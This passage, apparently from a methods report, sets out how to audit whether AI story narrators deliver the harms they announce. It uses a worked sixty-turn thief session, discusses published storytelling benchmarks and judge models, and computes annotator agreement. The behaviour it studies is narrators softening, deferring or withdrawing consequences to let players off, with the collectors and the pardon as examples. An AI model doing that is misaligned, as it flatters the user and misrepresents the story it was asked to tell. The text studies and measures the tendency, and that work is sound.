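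Human checkers will sometimes disagree about persistence. When experts reviewed 100 of the automated auditor's results for Ma and colleagues, they disputed only four. In all four, the auditor had reported a conflict with established facts, but it was debatable whether something had changed or what someone knew. An annotator should therefore quote both the passage that established the loss and the one that contradicts it.

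### Two pardons for the thief's brother

The brother's hanging shows why the code for cause is necessary. In both versions, the letter on turn 44 brings news of a royal pardon. In the original version, nothing before the letter connects the king to the brother, and the letter gives no reason for the pardon.

In the other version, the player spends turn 35 on a petition. The strongbox from Varga's counting house contained a second set of accounts, which show that he has been cheating the crown of taxes. The thief gives them to a royal clerk, along with the last of the silver, and asks for the brother's life. The clerk takes both and promises nothing. The letter on turn 44 says that the king has read the accounts and spared the prisoner.

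| Code | Pardon without a cause | Pardon the player arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Visibility | Report | Report |
| Cause | Another character (the king), unprepared | The player, through the petition |
| Persistence | No loss to test | The silver and the accounts should stay gone |
| Ledger status | Withdrawn by the narrator | Cancelled by the player |

The brother is spared in both versions, with the same outcome and visibility. Only the pardon without a cause counts as softening, because it removes the harm and puts nothing in its place. In that version, the player could have ignored the warning on turn 30 and lost nothing. When the thief arranges the pardon, the warning gives the player a reason to act, and the attempt could fail. It also uses up money and evidence that the thief could have used elsewhere, and this loss replaces the harm the narrator announced.

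A narrator can remove a harm without justification on-screen as well as off-screen. If a herald had arrived with an unexplained pardon while the rope was around the brother's neck, the player would have seen the rescue, but nothing in the story would have justified it. Reporting the pardon in a letter does make the missing justification less noticeable, since nobody has to explain the king's decision.

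One unexplained pardon is weak evidence of a tendency to soften, even though the annotator records it as a withdrawn harm. Kings do sometimes pardon people for reasons nobody ever learns, and a story in which every event followed from the player's actions would be strange. Stronger evidence comes from all the unprepared off-screen events taken together. If these events sometimes ruin the thief's plans as well, the world is merely unpredictable, but if they only ever help, the narrator is probably using them to let the player off.

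### Comparing harms with rewards

A narrator that often writes in summary might move most large events off-screen, including harms. Counting off-screen harms alone can't show whether the narrator treats harms differently from other events, so it helps to compare them with rewards of similar weight from the same narrator.

To compare rewards with harms, annotators rate the entries on the separate reward list on a matching scale: 1 for a small gain such as a free meal, 2 for a serious gain that the player could lose again, and 3 for a permanent one such as a title. They then give each reward the same visibility codes as the harms. No reward clearly matches death, so an analyst should leave deaths out of this comparison.

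Suppose two narrators each resolve 40 harms and 40 rewards of similar weight over many sessions. Both resolve 24 of the harms (60 percent) off-screen. The first also resolves 22 of its rewards (55 percent) off-screen, so it treats harms and rewards almost equally. The second resolves only 6 of its rewards (15 percent) off-screen, so it narrates most rewards in full but reports most harms indirectly, such as by letter.

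The second narrator tends to hide harm, but it may not be softening it. If all 24 hidden harms happen at full strength and their effects last, the narrator is closer to a Greek tragedian, who keeps violence offstage without reducing its consequences. If instead 20 of the 24 are weakened or cancelled without any help from the player, compared with 4 of the 16 harms played in scene, that would be good evidence that this narrator's hiding and softening of harm go together.

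### Content restrictions and the player's limited viewpoint

A narrator may also hide a violent scene because the company running the game forbids graphic violence or the player has asked to avoid it. Tabletop groups have long agreed on such limits. Big Bad Con's *Safety Cards*, a handout from a games convention, distinguishes a *line*, which keeps a topic out of the game entirely, from a *veil*, which keeps the event in the story but hides it, like a fade to black.

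If a veil on graphic violence fully explains why a consequence happens off-screen, only the visibility code should change. The narrator can cut away before the watch whips a ferryman, but he should still be unable to row the next day. Such a veil also gives no reason to hide a bankruptcy. An analyst can compare violent harms with non-violent ones of the same severity, such as the loss of a hand and the permanent loss of a family home. If the narrator hides both equally often, the veil can't explain the pattern.

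Lines are harder to handle because they can remove the harm. A narrator that respects a line against torture shouldn't announce torture at all. If a player draws the line after the announcement, or taps the *X-Card* to ask the group to edit out some content, the annotator closes the entry with a note that the players removed it, and the analyst leaves it out of the count. Hidden instructions cause more trouble. If a company has told its model to avoid all serious injury and the annotator can't see the instruction, the ledger will show softened harms but not why they were softened.

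The other innocent explanation is that the player's character was somewhere else. Many narrators tell players only what their characters could know, as Ma and colleagues require of the starting facts in their benchmark. If the brother is hanged in a city two days' ride away, the thief could sensibly learn of it by letter. For each off-screen event, the annotator should record whether the character could have witnessed it, and an analyst should repeat the comparison between harms and rewards using only the events the character could have witnessed.

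That check can fail because the narrator has much control over where the character is. If the player chose to leave the city before market day, the letter needs no further explanation. But if the player wrote that the thief would wait by the gallows, and the narrator then had a stranger arrive with an urgent errand in the next town, the narrator caused the absence. The annotator should note who moved the character and, in the second case, count the hanging as something the thief could have seen.

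## Auditing the ledger at the end of the session

An annotator who follows a session one turn at a time can make mistakes that only show up later. The annotator may miss an announcement, or fail to recognize a consequence that arrives under another name. The annotator may also not notice when the narrator undoes a settled entry, because the annotator no longer checks settled entries after every turn. An audit after the last turn can correct these mistakes. Nobody has yet tested the procedure proposed here.

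### The audit steps

1. Save a copy of the transcript that nobody can change.
2. Have a second annotator list the announcements without seeing the ledger.
3. Reconcile the two lists.
4. Search all the later text for each unsettled entry.
5. Read backwards from every major outcome to find its announcement.
6. Assign final statuses, with quotations.

The auditors agree on the list of announcements before they look for outcomes, for the same reason the first annotator opens entries without seeing later turns.

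Many chat programs let a player discard a reply and ask for another, so the saved copy should include any discarded replies. If the narrator had sent the collectors through the door on turn 45 and the player had discarded that reply, the final transcript would show no collectors. The auditor leaves such an entry out of the count, like a harm that a player edits out with the X-Card. The auditor also saves the running ledger, the model's name and version, its instructions, and any private notes the model wrote.

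The second annotator also works with the later turns hidden, and records a trigger and a severity for each announcement. This doubles the reading, so a project with hundreds of sessions might do it for only a random sample.

The auditors reconcile the lists by matching entries on the harm and the person who bears it, since two annotators may quote different sentences for the same threat. Suppose the second annotator of the 60-turn session lists the same four harms as the ledger, plus the raven on the windowsill. A third person, who has read only as far as turn 21, applies the admission test and rejects the raven. If the third person had accepted it, the entry would have gone into the ledger with the second annotator's trigger and severity, marked as late.

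Searching the later text for "collectors" can miss their return, because the story might call them "Varga's men" or simply "they". *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (Tian, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents software for answering questions about long stories that links a character's names, aliases and pronouns before it searches. With the model Qwen3-235B, it answered 70 percent of questions about film screenplays correctly, compared with 61 percent for a more conventional search system. In five attempts at each question, it got at least one correct answer for 81 percent of them, so a single search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the text contains nothing relevant.

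Tian and colleagues also warn that if the software misses an event or wrongly merges two characters, later searches can repeat the error. Software that confused the collectors with the city watch, for example, might present the arrest on turn 31 as the collectors' arrival. An auditor can use a program to suggest passages, but for any entry that is still due, the auditor should read every turn after the due point, which is 36 turns for the collectors.

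Settled entries are worth searching for too. In the 60-turn session, the ledger shows that the thief paid a small fine on turn 33 instead of losing a hand. On turn 47, while the thief is haggling over a boat, a court clerk returns the coins with the magistrate's compliments. The annotator was no longer watching that entry and mistook the clerk for background detail.

For the backward reading, the auditor starts from each death, serious loss, rescue or large gain and looks for whatever announced it. Reading works better than searching here because, as Tian and colleagues point out, a search can find the scene in which someone makes a decision but miss the earlier conversation that explains it. If customs officers had seized the thief's boat on turn 56, the auditor might have found a much earlier remark that unstamped boats are forfeit. Outcomes with no announcement go on a separate list, because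 a narrator that ruins the player without warning isn't soft, even if its ledger is empty.

Backward reading, like Yun and colleagues' dataset, captures only promises that the narrator kept, so the main count should exclude any announcement found only this way.

In the last step, the auditor supports every status with a quotation. An entry that is open at close has no consequence to quote, so the auditor quotes the announcement, the passage in which the trigger occurred, and the last mention of the threat, and records which turns the search covered. The auditor keeps the running status in the record beside the audited one.

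### How the session ended

The meaning of "open at close" depends on why the session stopped. This matters most for an entry that is already due but still has time left in its tracking window.

| Why the session stopped | What this implies for a due entry with time left |
|---|---|
| The story concluded | The narrator finished without delivering the harm, so it counts as undelivered |
| It reached a turn limit | The entry is censored, because the harm might have come on the next turn |
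| The player left | The entry is censored, but the threat may be the reason the player left |
| Something failed technically | The entry is censored, unless the harm itself caused the failure |

If an entry's window ran out before the session ended, the entry is indefinitely deferred, no matter how it ended. If an entry's trigger never occurred, the narrator has not broken a promise.

The auditor needs evidence that a story concluded, such as an epilogue. This is easy to find in systems such as *EvolvingWorld*, where a language model chooses the characters for each new scene and the story ends when it chooses nobody. It is harder to find in an ordinary chat, where the last reply may just describe a quiet evening. An epilogue can also settle an entry. "Varga never found the thief" withdraws the threat from the collectors, but "ten years later, the thief owned a vineyard" skips over the threat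 and leaves it open.

A turn limit that the narrator didn't know about is the least suspicious way for a session to end, because it comes from outside the story. A narrator whose instructions mention a limit of 60 turns could have planned for it, so the auditor should record whether the instructions mentioned a limit.

One player may quit out of boredom because no threat ever comes true, and another because the collectors are at the door and the thief is about to lose everything. The ledger then misses further deferrals in the first case and deliveries in the second, so the auditor can't assume that players left at random when calculating a rate from these sessions. The auditor should note any reason the player gave and whether a threat was about to be carried out.

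*EvolvingWorld* doesn't penalize the model for network errors, but it lowers the model's score when badly formatted output ends a run. In a ledger, either kind of technical failure leaves the outcome unknown, so the entry is censored. A safety filter that stops the narrator in the middle of a violent scene is an exception. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o completed only 1,774 of 2,000 stories, and they attribute the missing ones to safety filtering. If a filter cuts the reply off as the collectors raise the axe, the auditor should record a blocked delivery, because marking the entry censored would hide that the narrator had tried to deliver the consequence.

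### The extension probe

The transcript can't show whether the collectors would have come if the session had lasted longer. An auditor can investigate by copying the session as it stood after turn 60 several times and continuing each copy.

In the first kind of copy, the auditor plays a fixed number of neutral turns, which they write in advance and which neither seek out the threat nor avoid it. The thief buys bread, mends a coat and plays cards, but doesn't leave the city or sleep for a month. Ten turns would match a tracking window of ten opportunities.

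In the second kind of copy, the player brings up the debt. The thief might ask the landlady whether anyone has called about Varga's silver, which leaves the narrator free to answer yes or no. A line such as "I hear the collectors on the stairs" would test only whether the narrator accepts what a player claims.

Replies vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should make perhaps ten copies of each kind. The copies must use the same model version, instructions and memory as the original. If the company has since replaced the model, the probe tests a different model from the one that told the story.

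| After neutral turns | After a reminder | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The collectors come | Not needed | The threat was still live, and the narrator was slow |
| Nobody comes | The collectors come and take the silver | The narrator can carry out the threat but doesn't do so unprompted |
| Nobody comes | Someone has already paid them off | The narrator can recall the threat and softens it |
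| Nobody comes | The landlady has never heard of Varga | The narrator has probably lost track of the threat |

The narrator was still mentioning Varga's collectors on turn 52, so the reminder is more useful here for showing what the narrator does when it can no longer put the matter off. The results will probably be mixed. If the collectors come in three of ten neutral copies, the threat could still have been carried out, but a player would probably not have encountered it.

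If a delivery follows a reminder, the auditor must not record it as spontaneous, because that would credit the narrator with remembering what the auditor remembered. The reminder supplies the threat and a moment to act on it, both of which were missing. This kind of help can make a large difference, as it did when software supplied the due payoffs in the tests by Yun and colleagues. The narrator may also send the collectors because the player seems to want them.

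The same rule applies during play. If a real player asks about the debt on turn 50 and the collectors arrive on turn 51, the annotator marks the entry as delivered after a reminder. Otherwise, a narrator could look reliable only because its players kept reminding it of pending consequences.

Neither kind of copy changes an entry's status, so the results belong in a separate field. Even if the collectors arrive in all ten neutral copies, the player never met them in the original session.

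Asking the narrator what it had planned for the collectors provides only weak evidence, because a language model can invent a plausible plan from the transcript, and an auditor can't check whether that plan shaped any earlier reply. Mentioning the collectors could also affect later replies, so anyone who asks should use a copy of the session that the probe doesn't use. Notes that the software saved during play are more informative. If the narrator kept a list of pending events, and the collectors disappeared from it on turn 26, the auditor has a good explanation for their absence. If the list says they will come later, that shows only that their arrival was planned.

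### Abandoned plot elements in ConStory-Bench

Two published methods audit whole stories without a running ledger. The first is ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues' benchmark for finding inconsistencies in long stories. They gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Each prompt supplied little more than a premise, an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect. A judge model, o4-mini, then checked each story for 19 kinds of error. The six kinds in the timeline and plot category include "abandoned plot elements," conflicting dates, and effects with no cause.

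The judge extracts suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and decides whether each pair is contradictory. This works well for contradictions such as a character's blue eyes turning green. A broken promise is harder to find this way because there is no later passage to compare it to. The judge's instructions allow for this by making the second quotation optional.

In the test with planted errors, the checker found 120 of the 200 timeline errors. Another 27 of its reports matched no planted error, although some may have been real mistakes by the model that wrote the stories. In the main experiment, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made 0.024 timeline errors per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.128 and GPT-4o made 0.440. These models are now at least a year old. The figures combine all six kinds of error, and Li and colleagues give no separate result for abandoned plot elements.

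The counts may depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp made 0.129 timeline errors of all kinds per 10,000 words. Wan and Chen's judge found abandoned elements alone at about four times that rate in stories by a later DeepSeek model. The stories differed in length and in how the software produced them, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the newer model is unlikely to be that much worse.

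A count of abandoned elements per 10,000 words also leaves out the threats that a narrator carried out. If one narrator makes two threats in 10,000 words and drops one, and another makes twenty in the same length and drops two, the second has twice the count even though it carried out 90 percent of its threats and the first carried out only half.

In the thief's session, the checker could easily miss most of the softening. Its instructions define abandoned elements as those "never resolved or referenced again", which would exclude the collectors because characters mention them on turns 29, 37 and 52. But the instructions also list promised confrontations that never occur, so a judge could reasonably report the collectors or pass over them. The brother's pardon and the returned fine both resolve a threat, so neither counts as abandoned. The method also has no due point, so a siege that came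 a hundred turns late would count as resolved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can't distinguish a deliberate delay from an error.

### Thread management in EvolvingWorld

*EvolvingWorld* is closer to an interactive session, although it has no human player. Language models continue a classic novel from a chosen point, playing all the characters and keeping track of the world for up to 20 scenes of up to 50 interactions each. Judge models then score the result on 20 measures.

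One measure, scene continuity and coherence, covers the whole run. Its four criteria are the story's direction, the transitions between scenes, the pacing, and thread management. Thread management requires that "narrative threads are introduced, developed, and resolved; no plot lines are abandoned". This doesn't distinguish a thread the model dropped from one it left open on purpose, or from one still open when the run reached its limit. A separate measure of narrative progression gives credit for suspense that leaves hooks for later. A threat in the final scene could therefore raise the progression score but lower the coherence score.

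Each score starts at 50. The judge adds 1 to 10 points for every merit and subtracts 1 to 10 for every fault, and the total stays between 0 and 100. If the judge took off eight points for the missing collectors and added eight for a fine rooftop chase, the story would be back at 50. That might be a fair score for the story overall, but a reader couldn't tell from it that a threat had disappeared.

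With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 82 on this measure and GPT-4o averaged 51. These averages don't show how much of the gap came from abandoned threads. Changing the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Gemini 2.5 Pro raised Qwen2.5-32B's average from 18 to 45. With a ledger, an auditor could see which threads the two judges had treated differently.

Technical failures also lower the continuity score. If a run ends because the model produces invalid output while planning a scene, the software multiplies the score by *N*/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of completed scenes. A score of 80 after four completed scenes would drop to 64, even if the model had handled every thread well until then.

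A whole-story audit is still an easy supplement. Nobody has to follow the session live, and the audit can find dropped threads that never qualified for the ledger, such as a mystery that threatens nobody. An auditor could run one after reconciling the lists and check each reported thread against the admission test. Judges may miss more as sessions get longer, so an empty report wouldn't show that the ledger was complete.

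### The sixty-turn session after the audit

Suppose the session stopped at a 60-turn limit that the narrator didn't know about. The audit confirms five of the six results and changes one.

| Passage | Running result | Audited result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Varga's collectors | Open at close, last status due | Unchanged. With a window of ten opportunities, indefinitely deferred since turn 37 |
| 2. "Steal again and lose a hand" | Delivered in weaker form | Withdrawn by the narrator, because the clerk returns the fine on turn 47 |
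| 3. The cut that will fester | Cancelled by the player | Unchanged. The wound gives no trouble after turn 15 |
| 4. The raven | No status | Unchanged. It fails the admission test again |
| 5. The brother's hanging | Withdrawn by the narrator, off-screen | Unchanged. Nothing before turn 44 prepares the pardon |
| 6. The harbourmaster's reward | No status | Unchanged. He pays, and the thief keeps the money |

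The fine was the only penalty the narrator had imposed for any of the announced harms. The thief now has the coins back, though the player did nothing to cause this.

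## Checking human and model annotators

The audited ledger is still one reading of the thief's session. Another annotator might have recorded the raven, or decided that the collectors had effectively arrived when Varga's men saddled their horses. Before using ledgers to compare narrators, researchers need to know how much the result depends on the annotator, whether a person or a language model. A project with hundreds of sessions would probably use models for some of the reading.

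### Agreement on entries and on statuses

Two annotators can disagree about which announcements belong in the ledger or about what status to give each one. These disagreements need separate checks because annotators can compare statuses only for entries they both opened.

Suppose Ruth and Omar annotate the same five 60-turn sessions, and each opens 20 entries. When they match entries by the harm and the person who suffers it, only ten appear on both lists. They give nine of those ten the same status.

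Ruth and Omar's lists contain 30 different announcements, but only 10 appear in both. They agree on the status of nine of those 10, so reporting only their agreement on status would give 90 percent. Their overall results still differ widely, mostly because of the entries they don't share. Ruth marks six of the shared entries as delivered, and Omar marks five. Each also has 10 entries that the other didn't open, of which Ruth marks eight as delivered and Omar marks two. Ruth therefore finds that the narrator delivered 14 of 20 harms, or 70 percent, and Omar finds that it delivered 7 of 20, or 35 percent.

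This kind of disagreement is likely in practice. Thomson and colleagues' coders also agreed less on what counted as a pledge than on whether a party had kept it.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Percentage agreement has another weakness, which is that some agreement happens by luck. If a narrator delivers nearly every harm, two annotators who write "delivered" every time without reading will nearly always agree. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication scholar, developed a statistic that corrects for this:

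*α* = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement among the annotators. *Dₑ* is the disagreement we would expect if we pooled all their labels and reassigned them at random. Alpha is 1 when the annotators never disagree, 0 when they disagree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they disagree more often.

With two annotators and two labels, *Dₒ* is the share of entries on which the labels differ. If the annotators use *n* labels in total, of which *a* are "delivered" and *b* are "not delivered", then

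*Dₑ* = 2*ab* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

which is the chance that two labels drawn from the bag are different. Ruth and Omar used 20 labels on their ten shared entries, 11 of them "delivered" and 9 "not delivered". So *Dₑ* is 2 × 11 × 9 / (20 × 19), or 0.52. They disagreed on one entry in ten, so *Dₒ* is 0.10 and alpha is 0.81.

The same 90 percent agreement can produce very different values of alpha.

| Both say "delivered" | Both say "not delivered" | They disagree | Agreement | Alpha |
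|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 90% | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.00 |

In the last row, the annotators never agree on an undelivered harm, which is what the ledger is meant to find. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. With only ten entries, one changed label can change alpha a lot, so a project should pool many sessions before using alpha to judge its annotators.

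Alpha also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, and it can count some disagreements more heavily than others. An analyst could count "delivered" against "delivered in weaker form" as half a disagreement, and "delivered" against "withdrawn by the narrator" as a whole one. The analyst should choose these weights before seeing the labels.

Applying alpha to the decision to open an entry takes an extra step, because an annotator who passes over a sentence leaves no label. One solution is to label every turn by whether the annotator opened an entry on it. If neither Ruth nor Omar opened more than one entry on the same turn, both opened an entry on 10 of the 300 turns, only one did on 20, and neither did on 270. They agree on 280 turns, or 93 percent, although they share only a third of their entries. Alpha is 0.47, which makes the disagreement easier to see.

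This method would also count Ruth and Omar as agreeing if they opened different entries on the same turn. A project should therefore report the number of shared entries, 10 out of 30, next to alpha.

### A human check on 100 proposed pairs

Yun and colleagues had two annotators independently check a random sample of 100 setup-and-payoff pairs from their collection.

| Question | Accepted by A | Accepted by B | Agreement |
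|---|---|---|---|
| Is the setup accurate? | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Is the payoff accurate? | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Is the link between them valid? | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Is the pair valid overall? | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The text gives the overall agreement as 88 percent, but 87 percent fits the other figures better. If A accepted 89 pairs and B accepted 96, the number of disagreements must be odd because the two totals differ by an odd number, so it could be 13 but not 12.

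By the same arithmetic, both annotators accepted 86 pairs, A alone accepted 3, B alone accepted 10, and both rejected one. Alpha is only about 0.07. Models had already filtered out most of the weak pairs, which left the annotators very little to reject, so the low alpha doesn't mean they were careless. But a sample with so few bad pairs can't show whether two people would recognise the same ones.

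The task was also easier than keeping a ledger, because software had already picked out both sentences and the annotators only had to judge whether they belonged together. Nobody searched the summaries for pairs the software had missed. In the test by Li and colleagues, novelists looking for planted errors unaided missed more than four in five. The 0.95 for setups is therefore weak evidence of how often two annotators would open the same entry.

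The results suggest that once people are looking at the same passage, they will disagree about the payoff's link to the setup. These annotators did so in 12 cases, though they always agreed that the payoff was accurate. In a ledger, the equivalent dispute is whether a fire in the thief's room counts as the collectors' revenge. When annotators open an entry, they write one line describing what would count as delivery, which should settle many of these disputes.

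### How well models notice a payoff

Yun and colleagues had models read summaries sentence by sentence and mark the payoffs, without letting them take back a decision. The researchers counted a detection as correct if it fell within three sentences of the real payoff. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025) did best, but its results depended heavily on what they gave it.

| What GPT-4.1-mini received | Correct | Too early | Too late |
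|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the unresolved setup | 58.0% | 235 | 17 |
| Earlier sentences with wording similar to the setup | 48.6% | 306 | 7 |
| The setup with an explicit trigger | 69.8% | 166 | 11 |

The explicit trigger from the foreshadow, trigger and payoff triple also reduced the average distance between the model's guess and the real payoff from 8.85 sentences to 5.76. Showing the model similar sentences made it more likely to mark a payoff too early. Search tools therefore call for caution, because they might present every mention of "collectors" as evidence that the collectors have arrived.

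The other models in this test were small, dated from 2024, and did much worse. With a plain description, Llama-3.1-8B was correct 25.8 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 4.5 percent. Qwen2.5-3B marked 601 of the 629 payoffs too early. Current models would probably do better than any of these. Still, the explicit trigger helped every model, by between 1.5 and 11.8 percentage points. This supports the rule that annotators should write down a trigger when they open an entry. The trigger may not help annotators quite as much, because the triggers in the experiment came from finished stories.

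Early detection is a serious problem for a ledger because it hides deferral. If a model marks the collectors as delivered on turn 37, when Varga's men saddle their horses, it stops looking for them. Suppose a narrator fails to deliver 40 of 100 announced harms, and the model wrongly marks ten of those 40 as delivered. The ledger then shows only 30 failures. Annotating more sessions won't fix this, because nearly all the errors lower the failure count.

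The experiment also left out the case that matters most here, in which the payoff never comes, so a model that answered too early was wrong only about the timing. The collectors never come, so a model that checks after every turn from the fence's warning on turn 18 to the end of the session has to answer "not yet" 42 times in a row to be right. If it had a 2 percent chance of a false "delivered" on each turn, and the errors were independent, it would have a 57 percent chance of making at least one.

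### Six ways to misjudge a payoff

To find out why the models failed, Yun and colleagues had a model write a short explanation of each wrong decision, based only on the text available at that point. They then grouped the explanations into six types. The examples here come from variations on the thief's session.

| Type of error | Example | Effect on the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Premature triggering: the model treats preparation as the event | Varga's men saddle their horses, and the model marks the collectors as arrived | Hides deferral |
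| Deferred payoff not yet observable: the model assumes the payoff happened during a long gap | The thief spends two weeks in a rented room, and the model assumes the collectors came | Hides deferral |
| Thematic or event-level confusion: the model mistakes a similar event for the payoff | The city watch arrests the thief, and the model takes the watch for the collectors | Hides deferral |
| State tracking failure: the model loses track of a change in the story | The thief has moved out, and the model counts a raid on the old room as the collectors finding the thief | Can go either way |
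| Overly conservative triggering: the model waits for confirmation it doesn't need | Armed men take the silver, but the model waits until somebody says who sent them | Makes the narrator look late |
| Indirect or retrospective linking failure: the model misses a payoff told indirectly or afterwards | The landlady mentions that Varga has his strongbox back, and the model doesn't make the connection | Makes a delivered harm look dropped |

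Explicit triggers reduced premature triggering, the most common type of error, by 31 percent. They also reduced confusion between events from 34 cases to 26 and missed indirect links from 7 to 3. Missed links were rare in these summaries but could be more common in sessions where the narrator often settles harms off-screen. A model's explanation of an error may not give the real cause, so these types are more useful as a list of errors to test for than as an account of why they happen.

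### What three auditors found in one narrator

The choice of auditing model can also change the result. Ma and colleagues had three models from 2025 and early 2026 audit GPT-4o-mini as the narrator on all 100 films in NCP-Bench.

| Auditor | Runs with a fact conflict | Runs with a commitment conflict | Runs with a player-input conflict | Runs without any conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60% | 26% | 13% | 5% |
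| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64% | 32% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 41% | 15% | 0% |

The auditors roughly agreed about facts, but GPT-5.2 reported commitment conflicts in more than 1.5 times as many runs as GPT-5.4-mini. Commitments are the part of the benchmark most like announced harms. The three auditors probably didn't read identical text, because a confirmed conflict ends the run and the auditor's record of facts feeds into later turns. Some of the difference may therefore come from the stories.

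Ma and colleagues cite high correlations between the auditors, from 0.96 to 0.99 on one standard measure, as evidence that their overall conclusions don't depend on a single model. They don't specify which values they correlated. Whichever they used, correlation shows only that two sets of numbers rise and fall together. An auditor that always reported twice as many conflicts as another would correlate with it perfectly. The figures are therefore reassuring for anyone who uses one auditor to compare several narrators, but they don't justify comparing one narrator's score from GPT-5.2 with another's from GPT-5.4-mini.

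The problem isn't limited to conflicts. *Elsewise* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps authors see how their interactive stories might unfold. A model labels each round of play on a scale the author chooses, such as whether the ducks' advantage over a bullying goose is low, medium or high. According to a footnote, the labels can differ with the model and the prompt. A ledger whose statuses come from a model should therefore record the model's version and the exact prompt.

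### Whether human review could reveal missed cases

Experts reviewed 100 of the auditor's results for Ma and colleagues. They disputed only four, and found no errors among the commitment or player-input conflicts. This is good evidence that the auditor seldom raises false alarms, but much weaker evidence that it seldom misses anything.

In NCP-Bench, a run's final result is usually a reported conflict. If the auditor misses a conflict on turn 8, the story continues, and the final result may concern something else on turn 25. To find the missed conflict, a reviewer would have to check the earlier replies against the list of facts and commitments. GPT-4o-mini's runs lasted about 25 turns on average in the main test, so checking them all would mean reading roughly 2,500 replies. Ma and colleagues don't report that anyone did this. Their automatic second check can't find missed conflicts either,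 because it re-examines only the conflicts that the auditor reported.

Reviewing only the replies an auditor flags can't show what share of all conflicts it found. Suppose an auditor flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and reviewers confirm conflicts in 96 of them. The auditor found 91 percent of all conflicts if it missed 9 in the other 900 replies, but only 52 percent if it missed 90.

This matters even more for a ledger, because when a story defers a consequence indefinitely, there is no suspicious sentence for a reviewer to confirm. Reviewers therefore need to read some of the turns on which the model reported nothing.

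### Why judges find less in longer stories

Wan and Chen found that a judge asked to list every problem in a long text can miss many of them. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, read complete stories from an earlier version of NSTAgent and report all the contradictions.

| Length of story | Contradictions reported per story |
|---|---|
| 20,000 words | 3.7 |
| 50,000 words | 6.8 |
| 100,000 words | 9.3 |

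If contradictions had appeared at a steady rate, the longest stories would have had about 18. Wan and Chen think the judge was failing to list them all, though the longest stories could really have been more consistent per page. They therefore had the judge still read the whole story but report a contradiction only if the later of the two conflicting passages falls in roughly the last 10,000 words.

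To check whether the judge could still use information from earlier in a story, they planted pairs of explicit, contradictory statements in finished stories. The later statement was always in the final section, and the earlier one was just before that section, halfway back, or in the opening chapter. The judge reported all 120 contradictions, 119 of them in the right category, even when the two statements were about 101,000 words apart.

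These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the planted test, the judge had to find a conspicuous contradiction in a short section, and it could connect that section with something from 100,000 words earlier. In the original test, it had to find every natural contradiction in the whole story and list them all in one answer. A judge can remember earlier facts well and still produce an incomplete list. Wan and Chen also note that their test does not cover the subtle contradictions that models produce by accident.

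It is even less informative about dropped threats, which leave no second passage to compare. Wan and Chen had the judge look for abandoned plot elements across the whole story, and the counts again grew slowly. For NSTAgent with GPT-5.6 Luna, their figures work out to about 1.1 abandoned elements per story at 10,000 words and about 1.8 at 100,000. The longer stories may have dropped fewer threads per word, but the judge may also have missed many that were dropped.

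Three other findings matter for anyone using a model as an annotator.

- A weaker judge found 93 percent of the planted contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words, but only 53 percent in stories of 50,000 to 100,000. A project therefore has to test the model it will actually use, on sessions as long as its own.
- The judge raised false alarms. The researchers also planted 24 pairs of statements that were consistent with each other, and the judge reported a quarter of them as contradictions of the kind being tested. It reported some problem with 79 percent of them, usually a change of style, because the inserted text stood out.
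- A mismatch in the instructions had a large effect. In one run on 20 short stories, the instructions told the judge to report only what came after a marker, but the stories contained no marker. The judge found about 38 percent of the confirmed problems that turned up in either run. With the marker in place, it found about 91 percent.

The reports in those two runs were about equally accurate, so a person who checked only what the judge reported would have seen nothing wrong with the faulty run.

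### A checking protocol

These results suggest a protocol with four parts. Nobody has yet tested them together on interactive stories.

1. Ask the model about one entry at a time.
2. Require a quotation for every change of status.
3. Plant announcements whose outcomes are already known.
4. Have people review a sample that includes cases where the model found nothing.

If each question covers one entry, the model doesn't have to list everything. The model receives the announcement, the harm, the bearer, the trigger and the description of what would count as delivery. It can read the session up to the current turn, but answers only whether the harm happened in the newest turns. Asking after every turn takes 42 questions for the collectors alone, between turn 18 and turn 60. A project could save money by asking every five turns, as long as it still records the exact turn of any delivery.

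Software can catch invented evidence by checking that each quotation appears word for word in the right turns, but it can't check that the quotation means what the model claims. For example, "The collectors are coming" is a real line from the session, but a model could wrongly offer it as proof that they had arrived. A second question should be whether the quoted passage shows the harm itself, a report that it happened, preparation for it, or only a warning. A person should check the answer whenever it would decide an entry.

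Planted announcements test accuracy, which agreement between annotators doesn't measure. Ruth and Omar might both habitually ignore threats to minor characters, and they would then agree while missing the same entries. To plant an announcement, someone adds it to a copy of a real session, with or without an outcome. The announcements should concern minor characters, so that they don't disturb the main story, and should match the narrator's style, since the judge in the planted-contradiction test often reacted to the inserted text itself.

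Suppose the plant is a toll-keeper's warning that he will seize a carter's cart at the harvest fair unless the carter pays, and the carter doesn't pay. Different copies of the session can then test for different errors.

| What the copy contains after the warning | Correct result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The toll-keeper seizes the cart at the fair | Delivered | Whether the annotator notices an ordinary delivery |
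| His men bring chains to the fair but take nothing | Due | Premature triggering |
| The story jumps past the fair without mentioning the cart | Due | Assuming an outcome during a gap |
| A harbour official seizes someone else's boat | Due | Confusing similar events |
| A clerk says he saw the cart in the toll-keeper's yard after the seizure | Delivered, by report | Missing an indirect payoff |

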